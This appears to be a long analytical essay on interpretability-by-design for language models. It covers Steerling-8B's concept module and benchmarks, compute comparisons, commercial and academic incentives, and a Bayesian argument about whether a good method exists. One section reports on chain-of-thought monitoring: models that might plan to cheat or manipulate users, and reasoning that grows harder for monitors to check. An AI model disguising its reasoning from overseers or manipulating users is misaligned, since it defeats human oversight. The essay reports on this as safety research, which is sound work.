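Madsen and colleagues describe this as a small, fixed offset in the exponents, but such an offset changes the gap in loss as compute grows, and here the module's penalty shrank as the models grew. These numbers imply that, over a thousandfold increase in compute, the loss of the models with the module falls by about 7% relative to the ordinary left-to-right models and about 12% relative to the ordinary diffusion models.

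The penalty probably shrinks with size because every model carries the same concept library, an explanation the researchers also give. The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling's, so small models start with a severe handicap that fades as they get larger. The results are good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow over the range tested, but the fading handicap makes it hard to tell where the penalty will level off.

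Making up even a small penalty in loss can also take much more computing power. With α = −0.060, reducing loss by 1% takes about 18% more computing power, and making up a 3% penalty takes about 66% more. A company deciding whether to adopt the method would care about this extra computing power.

The experiment has no ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text as Steerling. Madsen and colleagues instead used the small models to predict Steerling's loss. They predicted 2.61 and measured 2.72, which is quite close, although another common formula gave 2.25. The result shows that developers can roughly forecast how well a model with a concept module will perform, but the experiment doesn't measure how much better Steerling would have been without one.

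The most important qualification is that the model includes a leftover part, ε, which bypasses its named and unnamed concepts. The 2025 post described a module with only those concepts and no bypass, but in the later experiments, removing ε hurt performance enough that the company kept it. The small penalty for interpretability therefore applies to a model with a bypass, much like the side pathways in earlier concept bottlenecks.

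Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling with six open models of similar size. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The six averaged 57.8%, with individual averages from 48.2% for Llama 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Madsen and colleagues say the others used 2 to 16 times as much compute, but the simple rule gives smaller ratios for some of them. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, only 1.1 times Steerling's figure. LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, was trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens, using about 1.5 times Steerling's compute, and averaged 61.8%.

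The benchmark gap is a poor measure of how much the concept module reduced performance, because there were also problems with the training. Guide Labs found that its training text contained too little maths and code, and that masking too many words late in training had damaged the model's general knowledge. Training on a further 150 billion tokens partly fixed these problems.

### What the interpretability tests measure

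Madsen and colleagues report four measures of interpretability, all of which improved with compute in the smaller models. These measures can be computed only for models with a concept module, so they can't be used to test whether Steerling is easier to understand than an ordinary model.

The most prominent measure is the share of each prediction that passes through concepts, which was 87.6% after the additional training. But this share includes unnamed concepts, so a model could score 100% even if its named concepts contributed almost nothing. This is possible because the training objective is explicitly designed to make the unnamed concepts account for whatever the named ones leave out. The share that passes through named concepts would be much more informative for a reader who wants to know why the model chose a word.

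The concept error of 0.002 is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. If a typical passage has ten labels, a module that gave every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,000, regardless of the text would score about 0.003. We can't tell how impressive 0.002 is without knowing how many labels a passage usually has.

For the third measure, a language model rated how well the words that each concept promotes match its name, with an average score of 3.77 out of 5. This measure is more convincing because training did not directly reward it, but it wouldn't reveal whether the concepts leak other information. The remaining measure, overlap between named and unnamed concepts, detects only linear relationships. The overlap rose sharply late in the main training run before partly falling back.

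One study did have people evaluate the labels. Eight annotators looked at lists of characteristic words for 34 concepts and rated how well various names fit. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This suggests that the library contains sensible concepts, but the study did not test whether the model uses them as named.

Steering tests more directly whether a vector means what its name says. Adding the "legal" vector, for example, should make the model write about law. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 concepts after the main training run, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 2. Steering expressed the concept slightly more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 compared with 0.91), but the text was much worse (0.97 compared with 1.59). About a third of the concepts never activated, however strong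 the steering. The researchers concluded that training had never included such interventions, so they added some during the later stage. This raised the concept score to 1.25 and the text quality score to 1.06, which made the combined score about the same as the earlier one for prompting.

The company deserves credit for publishing these weaknesses. But it sells Steerling and is the source of almost all the evidence about it, so outside tests matter a lot.

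### An outside test

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier release of Steerling on 400 short medical cases. The model recognised 51 of the 144 cases that described a dangerous situation. The team then tried to correct the model's mistakes by changing the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of danger.

The main results come from 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor. The best basic setting, which oddly turned the danger-related concepts off, corrected 17 of the 85 cases the model had missed but introduced errors in 25 of the 47 it had got right. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 and introduced errors in 29, but the difference between the two settings was not statistically significant.

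The experiment may not have tested the concept module well, although the results look very bad for it. Steerling's baseline answers involved random sampling, and Basu and colleagues mention switching to deterministic answers only for two of the other methods. If the model had answered every case again with a one-in-three chance of spotting the danger, it would have "corrected" 33% of its misses and "spoiled" 67% of its successes. Turning off random concepts corrected 31% and spoiled 62%. Much of what the researchers measured could therefore be chance variation in a model that was poor at the task.

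They also say the library consists of medical concepts, although Guide Labs built it from general web text, code and academic writing. They ran the test in March 2026, months before the company published its paper with the improved steering method. The fairest conclusion is that one outside group did not find useful control through Steerling's concepts on a task for which the model was badly suited.

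The same study tested post-hoc methods on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering with a sparse autoencoder changed nothing. Adding a direction computed from the model's own right and wrong answers corrected 19 of 79 misses and spoiled 4 of 65 successes, but only at the highest strength tested. This post-hoc method thus did better than the by-design one, though on a different model.

### Comparing the totals

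For comparison, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024), a large post-hoc project, is a collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of the company's Gemma 2 language models. Google DeepMind put the computing power at a little over a fifth of that used to train GPT-3, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP. A later release for the newer Gemma 3 models would add to that.

| What the figure counts | FLOP | Share of the Grok 4 estimate | How firm |
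|---|---|---|---|
| One weight-sparse transformer | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 6 million | Moderate; assumes one pass through the data |
| All the weight-sparse training runs | 8 × 10²¹ | 1 in 60,000 | Very weak; assumes 100 full runs |
| Steerling-8B, whole training run | 7.6 × 10²² | 1 in 6,600 | Firm; company figure that fits the hardware |
| Steerling-8B, concept module and labelling only | 5 × 10²¹ | 1 in 100,000 | Moderate |
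| Gemma Scope (2024) | 6 × 10²² | 1 in 8,000 | Moderate; based on a stated ratio |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | – | Outside estimate |

The totals for Steerling and Gemma Scope are about the same, but Steerling's includes training a language model from scratch, whereas Gemma Scope started with models that Google had already trained. A fair comparison would include the computing power used to train the language models for both projects or for neither.

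Leaving out the language model's training means estimating how much compute Guide Labs used specifically for interpretability. The concept module has 4% of the parameters, so training it took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The company also ran a 0.6-billion-parameter annotator over 1.5 trillion tokens. Running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training, so this adds 2 × 0.6 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹² ≈ 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Gemma Scope used roughly 13 times as much. The ratio is smaller if both totals include training the language model. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on about 8 trillion tokens, which took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Adding Gemma Scope brings this to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, between six and seven times Steerling's total.

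The comparison with Grok 4 is a fair way to show that nobody has documented a readable language model at frontier scale. The gap is probably wider than the table shows, because Grok 4 dates from 2025 and newer models have very likely used more computing power. The comparison is less fair as a measure of research effort, because most of Grok 4's computing power went into producing a commercial product.

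Anthropic's SoLU experiments might have used more computing power than Steerling. Their largest model had about 50 billion parameters, so training took about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and would have exceeded Steerling's total after about 250 billion tokens. If the model was trained on 100 to 400 billion tokens, as assumed here, it took 0.3 to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That range accounts for much of the uncertainty in the overall total of 1 to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. As with Steerling, very little of this computing power went toward interpretability itself, since SoLU barely slowed training.

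Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of weight-sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3. Such models currently take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train as ordinary models of the same ability. At that rate, matching GPT-3 would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6% to 63% of the Grok 4 estimate, assuming the method still worked at that size. Only a handful of companies could afford it. If better code and training methods cut this to 10 times as much, the same model would need about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1% of the Grok 4 estimate.

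## Have commercial incentives kept companies away from it?

Commercial incentives probably explain why no leading AI company sells a language model that is interpretable by design. They are a much weaker explanation for why so few researchers have tried to build one, because university researchers, who have no customers to lose, have mostly chosen post-hoc methods too.

### Who pays and who benefits

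Suppose that making its next language model interpretable would cost a company $20 million, in extra computing power or in sales lost because the model performs slightly worse. The company would gain $10 million because its engineers would find faults sooner. Other people would gain $50 million, for example because fewer patients would act on bad medical advice. The total benefit would be three times the cost, but the company would lose $10 million, so it would build an ordinary model.

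More generally, let c be the extra cost, b the company's own benefit and e the benefit to everyone else. The company gains from a readable model only if b > c, but the public as a whole gains if b + e > c. When c is between b and b + e, a profit-seeking company won't build the model, even though the public as a whole would gain from it.

Competition makes the problem worse. A company that cares about e and pays the $20 million anyway has to raise its prices or accept lower profits. A rival that doesn't pay can offer a cheaper or better model and win customers, which leaves the first company with less money for its next model.

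This argument may fail if the cost c is close to zero or b is larger than it looks. Courts or regulators may make the company pay for harm to others, which turns part of e into b. Customers may also pay more for a readable model, though they would need a way to check that it is readable. Researchers still find that some supposedly interpretable designs are not interpretable, so an ordinary buyer has little chance of telling the difference.

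The argument also applies mainly to products. A research project requires salaries and some computing time, but it doesn't make the company's main product slower or less accurate. At $500,000 per person per year, a team of six costs $3 million a year. A company may still decide not to fund research whose results it never expects to use, but that is a much weaker pressure than losing customers to a rival.

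### Profit from models nobody else can inspect

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has a different argument, in which the readable model may be the cheaper one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin describes COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A free algorithm called CORELS, applied to data from one Florida county, produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person

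- is male and aged 18 to 20;
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences; or
- has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The two models are about equally accurate, but no company could charge courts much for three short rules, because anyone who can read them can copy them.

COMPAS also shows how a bad model can harm people other than the company that sells it. Rudin notes that clerks make typing errors when filling in the survey. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of surveys contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A prisoner may spend longer in prison because of such an error, while the company that sold the model loses nothing.

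Rudin's argument seems strong for small models that work on tables of data and fairly weak for large neural networks. COMPAS isn't a neural network, and Rudin says it isn't even a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published the secret formula. With a large language model, a company can show customers which concepts contributed to an answer and still keep billions of weights on its own servers. The explanations might help a competitor a little, but not enough to rebuild the model.

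Rudin doesn't object to every commercial black box. In Duke University's *Opening the Black Box*, she says it is easy to see why a company would want one for recommending rain boots, since many factors are involved and secrecy protects the algorithm from competitors. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Rudin wrote with five colleagues, lists advertising among the uses that probably don't need interpretability, along with tasks where a person can easily check the result, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan. In such cases e is small, and the lack of readable models may just mean that few people would benefit from them.

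### What the laboratories publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the companies' websites and ran an automated search of a preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper in the single best-fitting category and used a language model to check their choices.

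In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers. Of these, 31 were about improving how models learn from human feedback, 19 (24%) about mechanistic interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. Only two (3%) were about "safety by design", and the researchers expected companies' incentives to work on that subject to stay weak. The institute's project page gives an earlier total of 61 papers because a fault in the code left some out of the first version.

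The 3% is for a category that Delaney and colleagues define as the search for alternatives to deep learning that might be safer, such as AI systems with mathematical proofs of their behaviour, or software that closely imitates a human brain. It doesn't measure work on interpretability by design, because concept bottlenecks and weight-sparse transformers are still deep-learning models. Work on them would more naturally go under mechanistic interpretability.

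The forecast also applies only partly to readable networks. Delaney and colleagues gave two reasons for it. One is that foundational, long-term research fits badly with companies' short-term priorities, and this could hold back readable networks too. The other is that nobody has a well-researched alternative to deep learning, but readable networks don't need one.

Their discussion of mechanistic interpretability is more relevant. They considered whether research improves a company's reputation, helps it meet regulations or makes its products more useful. Customers hardly notice interpretability research, but good work attracts technical staff. Rules that require explainable decisions would favour a company that understands its models, although the company might also worry that progress will bring those rules sooner. Better understanding may also lead to better models. A company can get most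 of these benefits by analysing the models it already sells, so it has a reason to fund post-hoc work but not much reason to change its architecture.

Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, a count that apparently dates from before the correction. They suggest that Anthropic's large share may reflect its values and history more than incentives that all AI companies share. That seems plausible, because all three companies compete for similar customers and staff, yet Anthropic published more than twice as many of these papers as the other two combined.

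The search also missed relevant work. When Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*) shared the study on the forum LessWrong, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, commented that it had missed about half of his company's output on the subject, and listed five papers and two blog posts. One of the study's authors replied that neither the title search nor the company's website had turned up most of the papers. Adding all seven items would raise the interpretability share from 24% to 30%, but a better search would presumably also find more papers in the other categories, so the true share could be higher or lower.

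In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke later estimated safety's share of the companies' publications, using a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index by title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that the count had missed safety posts on a separate Anthropic site. One also objected that laboratories rarely publish the work that improves their best models, so a count of publications can't show how they divide their effort.

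That objection applies to any such count, because a company that publishes its interpretability research and keeps its capabilities research secret will look more devoted to interpretability than it is. Neither count separates by-design from post-hoc work, so neither is a direct test of whether commercial pressure has kept companies away from readable networks.

### Companies that tried it anyway

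The three companies have not ignored interpretability by design. Anthropic published SoLU in 2022, and OpenAI announced its weight-sparse transformers in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). OpenAI called the project "a very ambitious bet" and a complement to post-hoc analysis. It published the method, and Gao and colleagues released code that others can use. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, followed within eight months.

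None of this contradicts the claim that cost keeps readable models out of products. Gao and colleagues think the expense makes it unlikely that anyone will ever train a frontier model directly with their method. They hope instead to learn how language models work in general by studying a fully interpretable model of moderate size. OpenAI proposes avoiding the expense either by extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models, which is a post-hoc approach, or by finding cheaper ways to train for interpretability that would be "easier to put in production". The company was willing to pay for the research, but cost is already influencing which version of the idea it might use.

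SoLU is better evidence against a purely commercial explanation because it barely reduced speed or performance, so c was close to zero. Anthropic then trained models that it expected to perform badly, and it says it stopped for a scientific reason. A company might prefer to give such a reason rather than a financial one, but Anthropic backed it with an experiment. If commercial pressure had been decisive, Anthropic would hardly have started the later experiments.

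Investors have also put money into the subject, including $207 million in Goodfire, though most of that probably pays for other uses of interpretability. Guide Labs is a more direct test of demand because its business depends on customers wanting a readable model. It has raised $9.3 million, which shows that a few investors thought such customers might exist, but not that they do. The sum is also small enough that the investors could afford to lose it.

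Press articles about what businesses might like are poor evidence of what they will pay for, though the press has sometimes presented business demand for interpretable models as obvious. VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* said that sparse models can help businesses understand how their models reach decisions, but OpenAI's sparse models were far too small for that.

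### Lenders and hospitals

Banks and hospitals have stronger reasons to want readable models, since they may have to justify a decision to a regulator, a patient or a court. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, a 2024 study, describes wide resistance to black boxes in finance and says the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has formalised this resistance in guidance on managing model risk.

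The same study gives a commercial reason why this demand might not lead to readable models. Companies have already invested heavily in black boxes, and they can protect that investment by selling an explanation tool alongside the black boxes instead of replacing them. The study also cites the difficulty of building interpretable models and a mistaken belief that black boxes always perform better.

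That belief can matter even where demand is strong. Rudin's statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, describes a 2018 competition sponsored by the credit-scoring company FICO, Google and several universities. Entrants had to predict from people's credit histories who would fail to repay a loan. The organisers didn't think an accurate interpretable model was possible, so they told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, newer algorithms have since produced models for the same data that fit on an index card and are as accurate as deep learning. Rudin develops such algorithms and isn't a neutral witness, but the competition's rules are evidence that a company in a regulated industry asked for post-hoc explanations because its experts underestimated interpretable models, not because those models cost more.

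Hospitals use some readable models. 2HELPS2B, from Rudin's laboratory, gives a critically ill patient points for patterns in a brain recording and converts the total into a risk of seizure. But it is a short scoring table, and the index-card lending models are also scoring tables or something equally simple. Regulated industries that want interpretability for tabular data can often get it without a neural network, so their demand may do almost nothing to advance the networks this estimate covers.

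Simple models work badly on X-rays and written records. Rudin says in the Senate statement that interpretable image networks such as ProtoPNet have become fairly popular, but are still much less so than black boxes. The law may not change that, because a rule that requires an explanation doesn't necessarily require an interpretable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Rudin makes this complaint about the European Union's data-protection law, which leaves unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate. If a heat map satisfies the regulator, a hospital has little legal reason to pay for an interpretable model.

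Making models readable can also help developers improve them, which would make b larger than the incentive argument assumes. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, it could find faults in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. If language models worked the same way, companies would have a selfish reason to make them readable. But the grid models were sparse and used meaningful features, and nobody has shown a similar gain from a readable language model.

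### Keeping written reasoning readable while it is cheap

AI companies have made more of an effort to preserve readable chains of thought. This work counts only under the broad definition, but it is useful evidence of how companies treat a form of readability that originally took them almost no effort to get.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published a joint paper arguing that people can read a model's chain of thought to catch it planning to cheat or manipulate a user (Crouse, 2025, *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*). They warned that this visibility might not last, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

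OpenAI later began publishing a related measurement with its models. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, a tester asks a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. OpenAI treats a low score as good news because a model that can't follow such instructions is less likely to be able to disguise its plans. The first model with a published score, GPT-5.4 Thinking, almost always failed.

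By late 2026, OpenAI was reporting that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra models was harder to monitor than that of their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*, a Turkish news report. The main problem is that Astra writes down less of its reasoning on some tasks, which leaves less to check. This doesn't mean that it easily fools its monitors.

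According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI researchers studied how the company's models changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked the models' loss of transparency to growing ability, architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power. Earlier OpenAI research had found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but takes more computation.

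For example, suppose a model with 10 billion parameters writes a readable answer of 5,000 tokens, and a model with 100 billion parameters writes 300 tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, the smaller model uses 2 × 10¹⁰ × 5,000 = 10¹⁴ operations and the larger one uses 6 × 10¹³. The readable answer takes two thirds more computation and probably takes longer to arrive. A company that handles millions of requests pays for that extra computation on each one.

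Webtekno also describes a design called recurrent depth, in which a model processes a question several times internally without writing out each round. Three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, publicly called for preserving the ability to monitor written reasoning. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking company policy and sharing sensitive information with an outside safety organisation, not for raising safety concerns, and that it supports further work on monitoring.

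This is probably the best support for the incentive argument. The company's stated view of the benefits hasn't changed, yet it appears to be getting less readability as readability becomes more expensive. But a more able model may need fewer written steps, just as a good mathematician skips lines in a proof, and that would happen even in a company with no competitors. The reported findings don't show how much of the decline each of the four factors caused.

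### Why universities mostly chose the same route

At the leading machine-learning conferences, there are probably between two and fourteen papers on post-hoc interpretability for every paper on interpretability by design. Many of those papers come from universities, where researchers have no customers, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

The simplest reason to prefer post-hoc methods is that they apply to models people already use. A researcher who finds a flaw in a popular language model has learned something that matters to its users immediately, while one who builds a readable alternative must persuade people to adopt it before the work benefits them.

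Analysing a finished model also takes far less computing power than training a new one. Running a million tokens forward and backward through an 8-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is about six minutes on one of Guide Labs' chips at the speed the company achieved, and more than a million times less computation than training Steerling-8B. Some post-hoc projects, such as Gemma Scope, are much bigger, but a doctoral student can do useful work at a smaller scale.

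The cost of computing explains why universities haven't built readable models with billions of parameters, but not why they haven't built more small ones. One training run for the weight-sparse transformers took about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly a week on a single chip of the same kind, which would cost a few hundred dollars to rent. A hundred runs would cost less than a doctoral student's salary. Hardware is also only a partial explanation, because chips that multiply dense blocks of numbers efficiently put sparse models at a disadvantage but handle concept bottlenecks and prototypes well.

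The way researchers publish may matter more. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, argues that reviewers accept interpretability papers for new methods alone and may dismiss practical applications as mere engineering. It adds that ordinary machine learning has benchmarks that quickly show whether a method works, while interpretability has no agreed equivalent.

Both kinds of interpretability research face this problem, but by-design work has to meet an extra requirement. Post-hoc researchers only have to persuade reviewers that their explanation is interesting, while by-design researchers have to show that their network is readable and also performs well. Performance does have established benchmarks, and the new network will often score below an ordinary one on them. Reviewers then see a precise loss of accuracy next to a vague gain in understanding, so a young researcher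 would be rational to choose post-hoc work instead. By-design projects may also take longer, because researchers have to train the network before they can interpret it, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

Education probably adds to the imbalance. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Rudin says that universities train researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable methods, and that standard software offers little support for interpretable methods. She also says that belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability has led many researchers not to try building interpretable models. She illustrates this belief with a chart from DARPA's call for proposals on explainable AI, which shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises. The chart has no numbers on its axes and isn't based on any data. A funder that assumes this trade-off may well attract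 proposals based on the same assumption.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* gives three reasons why readable models take more work. The constraints can make the mathematical problem much harder to solve, the finished model tends to reveal faults in the data that someone then has to fix, and researchers may need several attempts with experts in the field to decide what "interpretable" should mean. These difficulties affect companies and universities alike. Rudin adds that post-hoc explanation methods usually rely on derivatives, which are easy to compute. This gives them an advantage over rule lists and scoring tables, but a smaller one over concept bottlenecks, which researchers also train with derivatives.

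Commercial choices could also explain part of the academic preference for post-hoc work, even though universities are not trying to win customers. Most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights, so academics study the models that companies release, and nearly all of those are ordinary dense networks. Many doctoral students also hope to work at these companies, which gives them good reason to learn the companies' methods.

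### Observations that would separate the causes

The best evidence would come from seeing whether companies adopt a cheap readable design that outsiders have shown to work on a large language model. If they adopted it quickly, the earlier lack of readable products was probably due to cost. If they refused, Rudin's explanation or simple habit would look more likely. Neither SoLU nor Steerling meets that description, so this test has not happened yet.

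Comparing companies with universities would also help. If commercial incentives are the main cause, by-design work should make up a smaller share of interpretability papers at companies than at universities, after allowing for the size and type of model. Someone could check this by sorting the 657 conference papers on interpretability by route and by the first author's employer, but there may be too few by-design papers from companies to settle much. If a quarter of the papers come from companies and 5% of all the papers are by-design, we would expect about eight. Finding only four would fit the commercial explanation but could also be chance.

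Expense is another possible cause. Giving university groups enough computing power to train language models with billions of parameters would test this. If many of them used it to build readable models, expense had been holding them back. If they mostly trained ordinary models and analysed those, researchers' training, publication incentives and habit would be better explanations.

New regulation could help distinguish the reasons companies avoid interpretable models. Rudin has proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require a company that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker version seems more useful as a test, because companies would have to try interpretable models and publish the results, and we could see how often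 they rejected one that worked just as well. It would have to cover image and text tasks to provide evidence about neural networks, because on tabular data a company could comply by testing a short list of if-then rules.

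## What does the effort so far say about whether a good method exists?

We can infer very little from the effort so far about whether a good method exists for language models. The equivalent of about 20 full-time researchers haven't found a way to make a large model understandable without unacceptable tradeoffs, but a search of that size could easily have missed one. Their failure would be stronger evidence against such a method if other experts had stayed away because they had good reason to think the search was hopeless. An online discussion in 2020 raised both possibilities.

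### The 2020 exchange

In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student, argued that developers should be able to tell whether an AI system is dangerous by looking inside it before they release it. He wanted "mechanistic" transparency, which means understanding a network's algorithm well enough to know how it behaves on any input. Ordinary training might not produce transparent networks, and ones designed by hand might perform badly. So he hoped to use a regulariser, a penalty in the training objective, to make networks transparent "with little or no cost to performance". He had already written about mechanistic transparency in June 2018, according to *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

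He cited three papers as signs that this might work, and a commenter found a weakness in each:

- Networks can still train well when their weights may vary in only a few directions. The commenter pointed out that the directions have to be random, so this doesn't mean that a network with fewer neurons would do as well.
- Many different models perform about equally well on the same task, so some of them may be interpretable. The commenter compared this to arguing that there must be short professional basketball players because there are many players. Filan replied that Muggsy Bogues, at 1.60 m, played until 2001, but conceded that the conclusion doesn't strictly follow.
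- One regulariser makes networks behave like small decision trees. In a test on speech sounds, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the ordinary network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75. Filan agreed that this wasn't very good, but it was the first paper of its kind.

The commenter also expected understanding a network to cost too much. Training an image classifier cost about $50, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one. At $250,000 per person-year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Filan thought even 100 times the cost of training was probably too expensive, but he expected later efforts to be cheaper because researchers had learned what to look for. He said nobody really knew how hard the problem was, since most people didn't seem interested in trying.

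Another commenter doubted that there is a "simple basin" into which a regulariser could push an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. The term comes from picturing training as a ball rolling downhill across a landscape, where each point is one setting of the weights and its height is the training error. A basin is a low area where the ball can settle. A regulariser reshapes the landscape to make the ball more likely to settle among understandable networks, but this helps only if some of those networks also perform well. The commenter quoted the researcher Wei Dai, who guessed that a human-level system would have so many interacting parts that no team could follow them.

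Filan found a simple basin plausible and had some ideas about how to reach one. He suspected that intelligence has a fairly simple mathematical core, though he admitted his academic background might have biased him. He also argued that nobody had solved the problem partly because the world hadn't thought very hard about it.

The commenter suggested that perhaps nobody had thought hard about mechanistic understanding because it doesn't help much with useful work. Filan answered that the "market" for ideas was inefficient here, so an idea could be neglected and still be worth pursuing. He believed that few people had thought of this one, and that those who had were already learning things. For example, they had discovered that adding a picture of a baseball to a whale's fin makes an image classifier label the whale a great white shark.

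That discovery came from studying a finished network, so it supports Filan on whether understanding a network is useful, but not on whether training can make one understandable. The commenter's explanation is also about usefulness. If nobody looked for a method because they didn't need one, a method might still exist.

The pessimistic explanation has become less convincing since 2020. Many people evidently expect to gain something from understanding networks, since the leading conferences have accepted hundreds of safety papers on interpretability and Goodfire's investors have put in $207 million. But most of the researchers study networks that have already been trained, and they may see no need for a new kind of network if that works well enough.

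### What follows from finding nothing

Let h be the probability that a good method exists, as judged before anyone sees how the search went. Let d be the probability that the search would have found the method if it exists. Researchers can come back with nothing because the method exists and they missed it, which has probability h(1 − d), or because it doesn't exist, which has probability 1 − h. These add up to 1 − hd, so the probability that the method exists, given that nobody has found it, is

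h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)

Suppose h is 0.5, so 50 out of 100 possible worlds contain a good method. If d is 0.1, researchers have found it in 5 of them. We must be in one of the other 95 worlds, and 45 of those contain a method, so the probability that one exists is 45/95, or about 0.47. If d is 0.8, researchers have found the method in 40 worlds. Only 10 of the remaining 60 contain one, so the probability falls to about 0.17.

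| Probability before the search (h) | After a poor search (d = 0.1) | After a fair search (d = 0.5) | After a good search (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

An optimist and a pessimist disagree about as much after a poor search as they did before it. This is Filan's point about effort in numerical form. It doesn't show that h started high, and he relied on his other reasons for that.

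One argument for a high h comes from neuroscience, though it mostly supports a coarser kind of readability than Filan wanted. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that running a current through certain regions of a rat's brain was rewarding to the rat. They used crude electrodes and no modern statistics, and brains did not evolve to be readable. If an undesigned system is that easy to read, people who aim for readability should be able to do better. But finding a region linked to reward is much less than understanding how a brain reaches a decision, and researchers can already use probes to find similar links in ordinary language models.

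### Why a count of papers can't supply d

If n independent projects each have a probability p of finding the method, then

d = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, d is about 0.10 for the ten language-model projects from 2023 to 2025 counted earlier, and about 0.998 for the middle estimate of 600 by-design papers. Starting from h = 0.5, the chance that a method exists falls to 47% using the ten projects and to about 0.2% using the 600 papers.

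The second calculation is wrong because most of those papers had almost no chance of finding a method for language models. A better prototype network for bird photographs may be a real advance, but it doesn't show how to make a language model's knowledge of grammar readable. Effort raises d much only if it goes into the right kind of network, at a sufficient scale, with an idea that could succeed.

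Even well-aimed projects aren't independent, since many share assumptions. Suppose every project in the search relies on sparsity, and there is a 70% chance that sparsity is the wrong thing to train for. Then d can't exceed 0.3, even with thousands of projects.

Researchers also have to recognise a good method when they produce one. The field has no agreed test of whether one network is easier to understand than another, so somebody may have published a good method that nobody followed up. If researchers recognised only half of the good methods they produced, d would be half as large.

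The search so far is stronger evidence against an easy method than against a hard one, because researchers tend to try simple measures first. Filan hoped for a simple, mathematical measure of transparency because such measures are easier to add to training, and several researchers have already tried penalties for sparsity. For example, suppose there was a 20% chance of an easy method, a 30% chance of only a hard one and a 50% chance of neither. If the search would have found an easy method 60% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, then finding neither lowers the chance of an easy method to about 9% and raises the chance of only a hard one to about 33%.

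For large language models, a reasonable guess for d is between 0.05 and 0.3. With h = 0.5, the probability that a good method exists is then 0.49 if d is 0.05 and 0.41 if d is 0.3. Small image classifiers have had far more attention, so a continued failure to find a good method for them would be stronger evidence that none exists.

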